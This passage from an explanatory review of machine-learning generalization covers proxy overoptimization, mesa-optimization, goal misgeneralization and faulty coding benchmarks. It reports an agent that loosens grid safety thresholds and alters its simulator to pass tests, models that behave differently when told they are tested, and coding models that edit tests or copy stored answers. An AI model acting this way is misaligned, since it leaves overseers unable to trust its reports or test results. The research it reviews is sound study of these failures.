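In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to derive catastrophe from explicit assumptions. The objectives they study are "consequentialist", meaning that they score outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so the tests still pass. These changes raise its reward but also increase the risk of a serious blackout.

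Developers could fix that particular reward, but Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about people's preferences an objective would need to exclude all such failures. They compare two baselines. An agent that knows nothing about the world or people's preferences is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. An agent that knows the world perfectly and maximizes a random reward is far worse, because it might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of these baselines.

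To stay above the threshold, they prove, the objective has to contain at least

(1/a) × D

bits of information about people's preferences. Here a is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with a probability equal to the threshold and one with a probability equal to (roughly) the value of maximizing a random reward. If the threshold is 0.5, the value under a random reward is 0.001 and a is one in a billion, then D is about 4 bits. The objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot to collect in human ratings, but far less than the text used to train a language model.

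Marklund and colleagues suggest that the coding agent might need millions or billions of terabytes. That would require D itself to be measured in terabytes, so safe outcomes would have to be almost unimaginably rare. They may be, since nearly all possible sequences of logs and prompts are gibberish. But a short rule could exclude gibberish, and the theorem doesn't allow for short rules because it assumes that the true reward of each outcome is independent of all the others. Under that assumption, ratings of a million outcomes give no information about the next. Critics of Wolpert's theorem objected to the same assumption, which treats outcomes like independent coin tosses.

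A second theorem allows generalization within groups of outcomes that have the same reward, but not between groups. In applying it, Marklund and colleagues assume that reaching a group is no easier than reaching one particular outcome in it. This seems wrong for a group such as "the power stays on all year", which contains a vast number of outcomes and is often reached by grid operators. If a is one in two instead of one in a billion, the requirement in the example falls to about 8 bits. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalization to future work.

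The theorems also assume that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about the world. They don't cover designers who keep correcting the objective, or models that have fixed weights after training and may not be maximizing anything.

### When an imperfect proxy is good enough

Marklund and colleagues also prove that, however little information the designer can provide, optimizing some proxy by some limited amount does better than acting without information, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. They call this Goldilocks' law, but it does not show how to find the right amount of optimization.

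Limited optimization of an imperfect proxy can give users much better answers if the proxy's errors are well behaved. Suppose a developer generates 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. If predicted and true reward are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.7, the chosen answer's predicted reward averages about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and its true reward averages 0.7 × 1.77 = 1.24 standard deviations above the mean true reward. With only 16 answers, the developer is also unlikely to encounter an error in predicted reward that occurs once in a million answers.

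An imperfect proxy thus does harm only under certain conditions. Selection stops helping only if large errors are common enough to outweigh differences in the goal. It leaves people worse off than no selection only if large errors tend to coincide with bad outcomes, as in the emoji example. The optimizer also has to search widely enough to find those errors. A developer can look for evidence on each point by having people rate a random sample of the options the optimizer selects. The ratings show whether the goal is still rising at the current level of optimization, but they don't guarantee that it will keep rising with further optimization.

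### A right objective and a wrong learned goal

A model can also go wrong when the objective is right. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) separate the two problems in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The *base objective* is the one that training optimizes. Some trained models might themselves search over possible plans and compare them by an objective represented inside the network. The paper calls such a model a *mesa-optimizer* and its internal objective the *mesa-objective*. *Outer alignment* means making the base objective match what the programmers want, and *inner alignment* means making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

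Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward on all the training data. In a maze with a blue door and a red vase, the first goes to the door and the second to the vase. The two goals are like the functions f₁ and f₂ in the modulo-19 problem, which fit the same observations and disagree everywhere else.

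*The Inner Alignment Problem* (2019), a forum post by the same group, adds a case in which the training data do contain the missing information. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the base objective rewards light from the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But training selects agents only by their behavior, and an agent whose objective is to press the button behaves exactly like one whose objective is light.

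For verification, the two failures differ in whether the model's score falls. Maier and colleagues mention a well-known agent that learned to steer a racing boat in circles, collecting points without finishing the race. Its score stayed high because the objective was wrong, so measuring the same score on more races would not have exposed the problem. The agent that goes to the red vase gets no reward, so its developers could discover the failure with their existing score if they thought to test it in a maze with a blue door.

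Many models probably fit neither description, because a model need not contain a search. Hubinger and colleagues note that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without optimizing for that outcome. Observers can attribute a goal to almost any system that behaves consistently, but that goal predicts new behaviour only if something inside the system computes it. Sources also use the terms differently. Maier and colleagues apply "inner misalignment" to any failure to achieve the training objective, which would include a mango line that makes too many errors.

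If a model does contain a search, improving the model can make its behaviour worse. The forum post imagines a cleaning robot whose internal objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans well because it mistakenly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. Once it learns that the dirt still exists, it has no reason to go on cleaning, and earlier tests would not have predicted the change.

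## Controlled experiments: models equal on tests but different elsewhere, and over-optimized proxies

The theorems so far show that a model can do well on its training data, its test set or its objective and still fail elsewhere. They give little information about how often this happens to the models people train. To find out, researchers have run experiments that change one thing at a time, such as the labels, the test images, the random numbers used in training or a single sentence in the prompt.

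### Training on random labels

The random-label experiment mentioned in the section on compression shows how little a perfect fit proves. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several networks on the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10, once with the real labels and once with random ones. They kept the settings the same and switched off the usual regularization:

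| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, real labels | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.6 million | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.4 million | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| One hidden layer | 1.2 million | 100% | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

Guessing among CIFAR-10's ten categories gives 10% accuracy. On ImageNet, a larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million random labels in 1,000 categories, without retuning. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on real ones, and the networks also fitted images of pure noise. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted all the labels, and test error rose steadily with the share of random ones.

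A network does not have to be very large to fit arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that a simple network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs with d features each. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images of 3,072 numbers each, that comes to 103,072 weights, less than a tenth as many as the networks in the table had.

The same network can therefore have perfect training accuracy and a test accuracy of either 86% or 10%, so no guarantee that depends only on the network and the training algorithm can ensure a small gap between training and test accuracy. One such guarantee is a bound based on *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the best hypothesis in a class can match random labels. For two labels, this complexity ranges from 0 to 1, and the experiment suggests that it is close to 1 for these networks.

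The experiment does not explain why the networks do well with real labels. It is also not evidence against held-out tests, since 100 test images would be enough to tell 86% accuracy from 10%. Regularization had some effect, since AlexNet failed to fit the random labels when the researchers added a penalty on large weights.

*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) later found that networks learn something even from random labels. When networks trained on random labels were trained further on new images, the first stage sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. It could help because the weights had aligned with the main directions in which the images vary, which do not depend on the labels.

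### Rebuilding two well-known test sets

By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years. Such reuse can inflate scores, as the section on statistical theory explained. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked for this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets with the original procedures. They took 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images from the same larger collection as the originals. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period to the originals and gave paid annotators the original instructions.

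Every model did worse on the new images:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best CIFAR-10 model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| Random features (an older method) on CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| Best ImageNet model | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| AlexNet on ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Sampling error cannot explain drops of this size, because it is at most about one percentage point for 10,000 images. The two remaining explanations are that researchers tuned their models to the old test images and that the new images come from a slightly different distribution.

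For a single model these two effects are hard to separate, so Recht and colleagues compared many models. Later models had more opportunity for tuning to the old test set, so if tuning caused the drop, they should have lost the most. In fact they lost less. A straight line fits the results on each data set well:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

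An increase in accuracy from 90% to 95% on the old CIFAR-10 test set, for example, corresponds to an increase from about 79% to 88% on the new one. The rankings also changed little. The top ImageNet model fell to third place and the fourth model rose to first, while AlexNet stayed in 64th place.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test set. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced much of the ImageNet drop to a subtle flaw in how Recht's team had matched new images to old ones. The team used the share of annotators who accepted each label, but that share is noisy when each image has few annotators, so some difficult images looked easy. Correcting for this left about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

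The old ImageNet scores were therefore a good guide for choosing between models, but a developer who used them to promise 83% accuracy on newly collected photographs would have been off by 11 points. For the original test set of 50,000 images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.6 points. The error was larger because the inequality assumes that old and new images come from the same distribution, which was false here even though careful researchers had tried to make it true.

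### Equal scores, different behaviour

While the models in that study differed widely in accuracy, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied models with nearly the same accuracy in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. Such predictors may behave very differently on other data.

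Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects others at a rate β per day and stays infectious for D days. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data reveal only this difference. Suppose that it is 0.2 per day. Both of these settings fit:

| β | D | Growth rate | Share of population infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 days | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 30% |
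| 0.7 | 2 days | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 5% |

The numbers are invented. The setting a program returns depends on where it starts its search. A study of how long patients stay infectious would help, but more early data would not.

D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. The researchers tested them on ordinary images, on versions with heavy artificial damage, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that shows familiar objects in varied settings:

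| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Their small differences on ordinary images hardly predicted which copies would do better on damaged images. A developer who picked the copy with the best score on ordinary images would have done little better on pixelated images than one who picked a copy at random.

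Most of the drop was common to all the copies, though. Pixelation lowered their scores by 56 points on average, while changing the seed moved the result by only a few points. Underspecification explains the differences between copies, but not the drop they shared. D'Amour and colleagues consider changing the seed a conservative test, since it reaches only some of the predictors that fit the data equally well.

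They found similar variation in other fields, with evidence of uneven strength:

- Ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease varied more on 287 images from a new type of camera than on 3,712 standard test images. The smaller sample does not easily explain this (p = 0.007).
- Among 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure trained mainly on British patients, accuracy for other British patients said little about accuracy for "non-British" patients (a correlation of 0.135).
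- They trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All were right 96.0% to 96.5% of the time, but how closely their guesses followed the real share of women in each occupation varied from a correlation of 0.26 to 0.51.
- Ten networks that classify skin conditions varied in their accuracy on particular skin types, but for only one of the four types tested was chance an unlikely explanation (p = 0.03).

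The skin result is weak evidence because, with four skin types tested, chance alone would give at least one p-value that low about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, trained several models together and, to bring out differences between them, penalized them for reacting to the same small changes in the input. In one experiment, three models gave the same answers to most questions about pictures but relied on different parts of the pictures. Teney and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, accuracy on familiar data can't be used to choose a model for unfamiliar data. For example, if cars always appear in cities and birds in nature, a model that recognizes backgrounds scores as well as one that recognizes birds, and choosing between them requires knowing that the label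 refers to the bird.

This need not conflict with the straight lines that Recht and colleagues found, because their ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy and their new images closely resembled the old ones. A developer can learn a lot about how two models will compare on such images from a ten-point gap on a familiar test, but she learns almost nothing about how they will compare on pixelated images from a gap of a tenth of a point.

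### Where repeated training runs of a language model agree

Researchers rarely train a large language model more than once, because of the cost. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) therefore used small models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and added nine training runs to the existing one for each size. The runs differed in their starting weights and in how the training text was shuffled.

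For a given size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across runs. Only two of the 50 runs stood out. Both were at the largest size and had sudden spikes in training loss.

The runs agreed much less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ended at about 0.5. On four-option questions, if each run chooses every option equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means two runs give the same answer 62.5% of the time.

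Such a comparison can reveal errors without labels. If two runs disagree on 37.5% of questions and each question has one right answer, at least one run is wrong whenever they disagree. Their average error rate is therefore at least half that, or about 19%. Agreement is weaker evidence that the runs are correct, because runs trained on the same text can learn the same mistakes from it.

The runs also varied considerably on tests of gender bias. D'Amour and colleagues interpret such variation as a real difference between models. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that in their own case it mostly reflects unreliable tests, such as ones with too few questions. Repeating the measurement with new questions could help decide between these explanations, since a real difference should reappear.

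Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that five of the runs at each size gave to the next token, using 4,662 tokens of text that the models had not trained on. Similarity went through four phases:

1. Until about step 16 of training, all runs gave nearly equal probability to every token, so they were similar.
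2. By step 256 they had become much more similar, because all of them had learned how common each token is.
3. From then until about step 2,000 they diverged, as they began to use the preceding text in different ways.
4. After that, the larger models slowly became more similar again. The smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started.

The average loss fell through all four phases, so the runs kept improving at prediction even while they were becoming less alike. By the end, they agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they were further apart than before training. Rare tokens contribute little to the average loss, so a low average loss does not show that a model's predictions are stable where the training text had few examples.

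Fehlauer and colleagues used only English text and a small sample. Larger models agreed more in their experiments, which suggests that today's much larger models may agree even more. But the models they tested had at most 410 million weights, so the trend is weak evidence about models thousands of times that size.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The agent in the previous section was trained in mazes where every door was red, so it might learn to seek either doors or red things. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with agents trained in situations built to be ambiguous in this way.

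Their main experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid obstacles and enemies. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. A program generated a wide variety of levels, so the agent could not memorize a sequence of moves. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin. It had kept its skills but behaved as if its goal were to move right. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. In a capability failure, the agent would have got stuck or died.

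They found the same pattern in other games:

- An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour rather than shape.
- An agent that got its reward for opening chests, each of which required a key, trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it often collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

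The objective was right in all these cases, assuming the developers wanted the agents to reach coins, cheese and lines and to open chests. The CoinRun agent would have scored excellently on a held-out test of new levels of the same kind as the training levels.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could also find them elsewhere. But in the cheese maze, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese's position varied over quite a large region.

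These remedies work when somebody already knows what is ambiguous. The researchers had fixed the coin's position themselves, so they knew what to vary. A developer who hasn't noticed a regularity in the training data doesn't know this. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a method that doesn't require such knowledge. Its agent kept learning, without rewards, in levels with randomly placed coins, and then pursued the coin. The method still needed access to the new levels, much as the methods in the section on changed conditions need unlabelled inputs.

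The experiments do not show that the agents represented a goal internally. Langosco and colleagues define goal-directed behaviour by how well a goal predicts what an agent does, and "move right" predicted the CoinRun agent's behaviour better than alternatives such as "move to the wall". Their agents were also small networks playing simple games. The results show that an agent trained on a correct objective can competently pursue something else, but not how often this happens in language models.

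### One sentence that announces a test

A model might also behave differently because something in its input indicates a test. Arvan's argument about language models, discussed in the section on logic, depends on how often this happens. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) measured the effect of one such signal on 20 language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

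Chupilkin told each model that it led a country and was deciding whether to start a full-scale war. The prompt described the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost, each as "low" or "high", which gives 2⁵ = 32 scenarios. The model rated its willingness to order the war from 0 to 100. Chupilkin ran every scenario ten times with the original prompt and ten times with "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start. Across 20 models, this gives 20 × 32 × 10 × 2 = 12,800 ratings.

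The sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, a fall of 13.4 points (95% confidence interval 10.7 to 16.2). All 20 models gave lower ratings. The falls ranged from 5.4 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 26.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which almost always answered 0 when the sentence was included.

The sentence also changed which facts mattered. Without it, the probability of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models, and civilian victims had the largest effect for the other three. With it, civilian victims came first for 12 models and success for eight. Because the ratings were also less spread out, Chupilkin compared the effects in standard deviations:

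| Change from low to high | Effect without the sentence | Effect with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The table gives the size of each effect. The first two raise willingness and the others lower it. On average, the models did not clearly give more weight to civilian deaths, since that change is small enough to be due to chance. They gave less weight to the prospects of success, support at home and the other costs of war.

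Chupilkin does not claim that any model was being deceptive. We also cannot tell from the design which words had the effect. "Human values" may have worked as an instruction to be humane. If so, a sentence that never mentioned a test might lower the ratings just as much. Comparing a sentence that includes only "tested" with one that includes only "human values" would help to separate the two effects. The scenarios were also highly stylized, and the models were not a random sample.

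Even so, the result matters for anyone who relies on tests that announce their purpose. Results from these tests support estimates for prompts that contain the announcement, but ordinary users don't include it. Many safety tests make no such announcement, however, and the experiment doesn't show whether models react to subtler signs of a test.

### What a finite behavioural test can identify

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns the worry about tests into a theorem. It concerns a test in which evaluators observe only a model's behaviour, and it has three assumptions:

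1. The test covers a finite set of possible conversations.
2. Models can respond to signs that a test is under way.
3. There are two models with different underlying aims that behave identically in every conversation the test covers and differently in some others.

No test limited to those conversations can distinguish the two models. The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's messages and of the model's replies. Both factors are the same for the two models, so every possible test result is equally probable for both.

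The theorem is correct, but its conclusion follows almost entirely from the third assumption. If two models behave identically throughout a test, the test can't distinguish them, whether or not either model can recognize the test. This applies the counting argument from the section on logic to conversations. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result rather than a universal impossibility, and says that behavioural tests remain informative. The theorem doesn't cover evidence from inside the model, such as its weights.

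Statistical guarantees about a model's behavior depend on whether it can recognize a test. If evaluators draw enough test conversations at random from real use, Hoeffding's inequality applies, and they will probably catch a model that misbehaves in 5% of real conversations. But if something in the test conversations reveals that they are tests, they are no longer a random sample of real ones, and the model may behave well in all of them.

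In an example by Santos-Grueiro, an agent has to cross a grid that contains deadly lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails, but only half of the layouts it meets in use do. An agent that takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut otherwise would pass all 1,000 tests. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate in layouts with guardrails is probably below 0.3%, but in use it would take the shortcut about half the time.

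A second result in the paper is more useful, because it limits how far behaviour in tests and in use can differ. Let I be the information that everything the model sees carries about whether it is in a test, measured in natural-log units, with tests and real use equally common. For any kind of behaviour, the difference between its probability in tests and its probability in use is at most

√(2I)

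Suppose the only clue is a feature that correctly indicates "test" or "real use" 55% of the time. Then I is about 0.005, and the difference is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If nothing distinguishes the two, the difference is zero. Evaluators can therefore aim to make tests resemble real use as closely as possible. But a difference of 10 points would be far too large for a catastrophic action, and it is hard to measure I for a model that might detect clues the evaluators have missed.

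Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply fully when a prompt openly indicated an evaluation and to behave differently when the same intent was only implicit. This shows that someone can deliberately produce such a model with ordinary training, but not how often one arises by accident.

### Over-optimizing a reward model

The previous section showed that selecting hard for a proxy can first help and then harm, depending on the proxy's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Doing so with human judges would have taken a very large number of ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights, which they called the "gold" model, instead. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights,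 on up to 90,000 of these comparisons to predict its choices.

They then optimized a chatbot against each proxy, both by *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and by reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot's weights. They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n and equals ln n − (n − 1)/n.

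The gold score rose at first and later fell. These formulas fitted it well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. To see what the first formula implies, take α = 1 and β = 0.25 (invented values):

| Answers generated per question | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
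| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen.

Larger proxies had a smaller β for best-of-n, so the gold score began to fall later. Training proxies on more comparisons generally helped too, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Penalizing divergence did not raise the gold score reached at a given divergence, and its effect was similar to stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

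The decline also rules out the harmless case from the previous section, in which the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues suggest that the decline happens mostly because optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For instance, a proxy trained on ordinary answers may learn that longer ones are better and then give high scores to answers that are far too long.

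The main limitation is that the "true" reward was itself a model. The experiment measures how a proxy departs from this gold model, without testing whether the gold model matches what people want. Both were versions of GPT-3, so they may have shared errors that human judges would not make. The gold model was also perfectly consistent in its choices, unlike people. The formulas may describe how over-optimization develops in general, but they don't show how far developers can safely optimize a chatbot for real users.

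A similar pattern appears in some newer methods that train the chatbot directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with about half the typical error of a simple quadratic curve. The language model GPT-4 stood in for the human judge, so the same limitation applies.

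Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. From M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward is at most

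σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of n normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln n) above the mean.

If p is 0.01, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3σ, and a million allow at most 4.5σ. A hundred times as much data raises the limit by only about 37%. With 10,000 comparisons, letting the divergence grow beyond 5.3 does not raise the limit and risks over-optimization.

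This prediction assumes independent rewards, as Marklund and colleagues' theorem about catastrophe did, and the same objection applies because real reward models generalize from one answer to another. Still, the predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in an experiment with up to 300,000 comparisons. The gold standard was again a model rather than a group of people. It had 70 billion weights, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion.

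### Models that exploit their graders

Gao and colleagues thought their formulas might break down for models capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which their own models were not. Newer studies describe behaviour closer to this. Some automatically graded coding models have changed the tests, looked up stored answers or written code that handles only the tested cases. The grader then records a success although the task is not done.

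Cheating can make it unclear what a model's score means. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. In a June 2026 post, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating count as failures, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR did not consider the figures robust.

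Sample-size formulas do not help with a difference of this kind. Testing more tasks would reduce the random error in both figures, but the choice between them depends on what counts as completing a task. If the question is how much useful work the model would do for an employer, cheating should probably count as failure, since an employer gains nothing from a program that only appears to work. Somebody then has to detect the cheating, and any cheating that goes unnoticed still raises the lower figure.

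## Observation: benchmarks and systems in use

In an experiment, researchers choose what to vary, set up a comparison and count every trial. Records of benchmarks and systems in use usually lack these advantages. Developers may publish only their good results, and hospitals rarely switch off a model for half of their patients to create a comparison. Three reports of a chatbot recommending a lethal dose might come from ten thousand conversations or ten billion. But these records cover conditions that no experimenter thought to include, and they show how people react to a model when their patients or their money are at stake.

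### A coding benchmark with faulty tests

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a problem report and the code from before programmers fixed it, and has to change the code. Hidden tests check that the problem is gone and that the rest of the program still works. Some of the original tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Many developers reported their models' scores on this set at release.

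By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 tasks:

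- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions, so a working solution with any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description left out. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
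- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody can solve them fairly, a model without inside knowledge can score at most about 84%, so the best score was already close to the ceiling. The audit could have missed the opposite fault, tests that accept bad solutions, because these occur mostly in tasks that models pass, and OpenAI looked only at tasks that a model often failed.

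Some models had information about the tasks that was not in the task descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not specify. The model's written reasoning included this parameter and the approximate software version that introduced it.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three models from different developers had memorized, questioning them over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. This shows that the models had been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI also found evidence that models do better on tasks they were trained on, but it does not estimate how many points this added to any model's score.

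### Leaked answers and wrong measurements

A benchmark with leaked answers is no longer a held-out test, and a benchmark with bad tests measures the wrong thing even if no model has ever seen it. In the terms of the mango example, the shopper's 100 test mangoes might include some that the learner trained on, or the person tasting them might have a cold. More test mangoes would not help in either case, and the remedies differ:

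| Fault | Effect on the score | Do new tasks help? |
|---|---|---|
| The model saw the answer in training | Too high | Yes, until they leak as well |
| Tests reject correct solutions | Too low | Only if someone writes better tests |
| Tests accept incomplete solutions | Too high | Only if someone writes better tests |

The faults can also interact, because narrow tests make leaked answers more useful. A model that remembers the original fix knows which function name such a test expects, while an equally skilled model that has to work out the solution fails if it chooses a different name.

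Replacing a benchmark's tasks can leave the second kind of fault in place. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended switching to Scale AI's harder *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025). The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this set too. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

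The best model's pass rate of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks are sound, so the model passed at least 105 broken ones. In about 69 tasks, the fault the engineers chose most often was that the tests checked too little, which makes passing easier. Even if the model passed all of these, it also passed at least 36 tasks with some other main fault, such as a test that demands something the description omits. A model can pass such a task by guessing well or by knowing the answer.

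OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of memorized answers on SWE-bench Pro than on its predecessor, but models can also look answers up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories.

OpenAI's models compete on these benchmarks, so it has a stake in what its audits find. The forum discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit, which found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's figure, but OpenAI also counted tasks that were too easy to pass.

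Leaks are difficult to rule out elsewhere too. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies that found that no method detects leaks reliably in all settings. They also describe selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. If a company tests 20 equally good versions and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best score will be about 19 points too high on average. Readers can use the union bound to correct for this only if they know how many versions the company tested.

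### A sepsis model in hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

The usual measure of such a model is the *area under the curve*, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who gets sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who does not. The AUC is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for a model that guesses at random.

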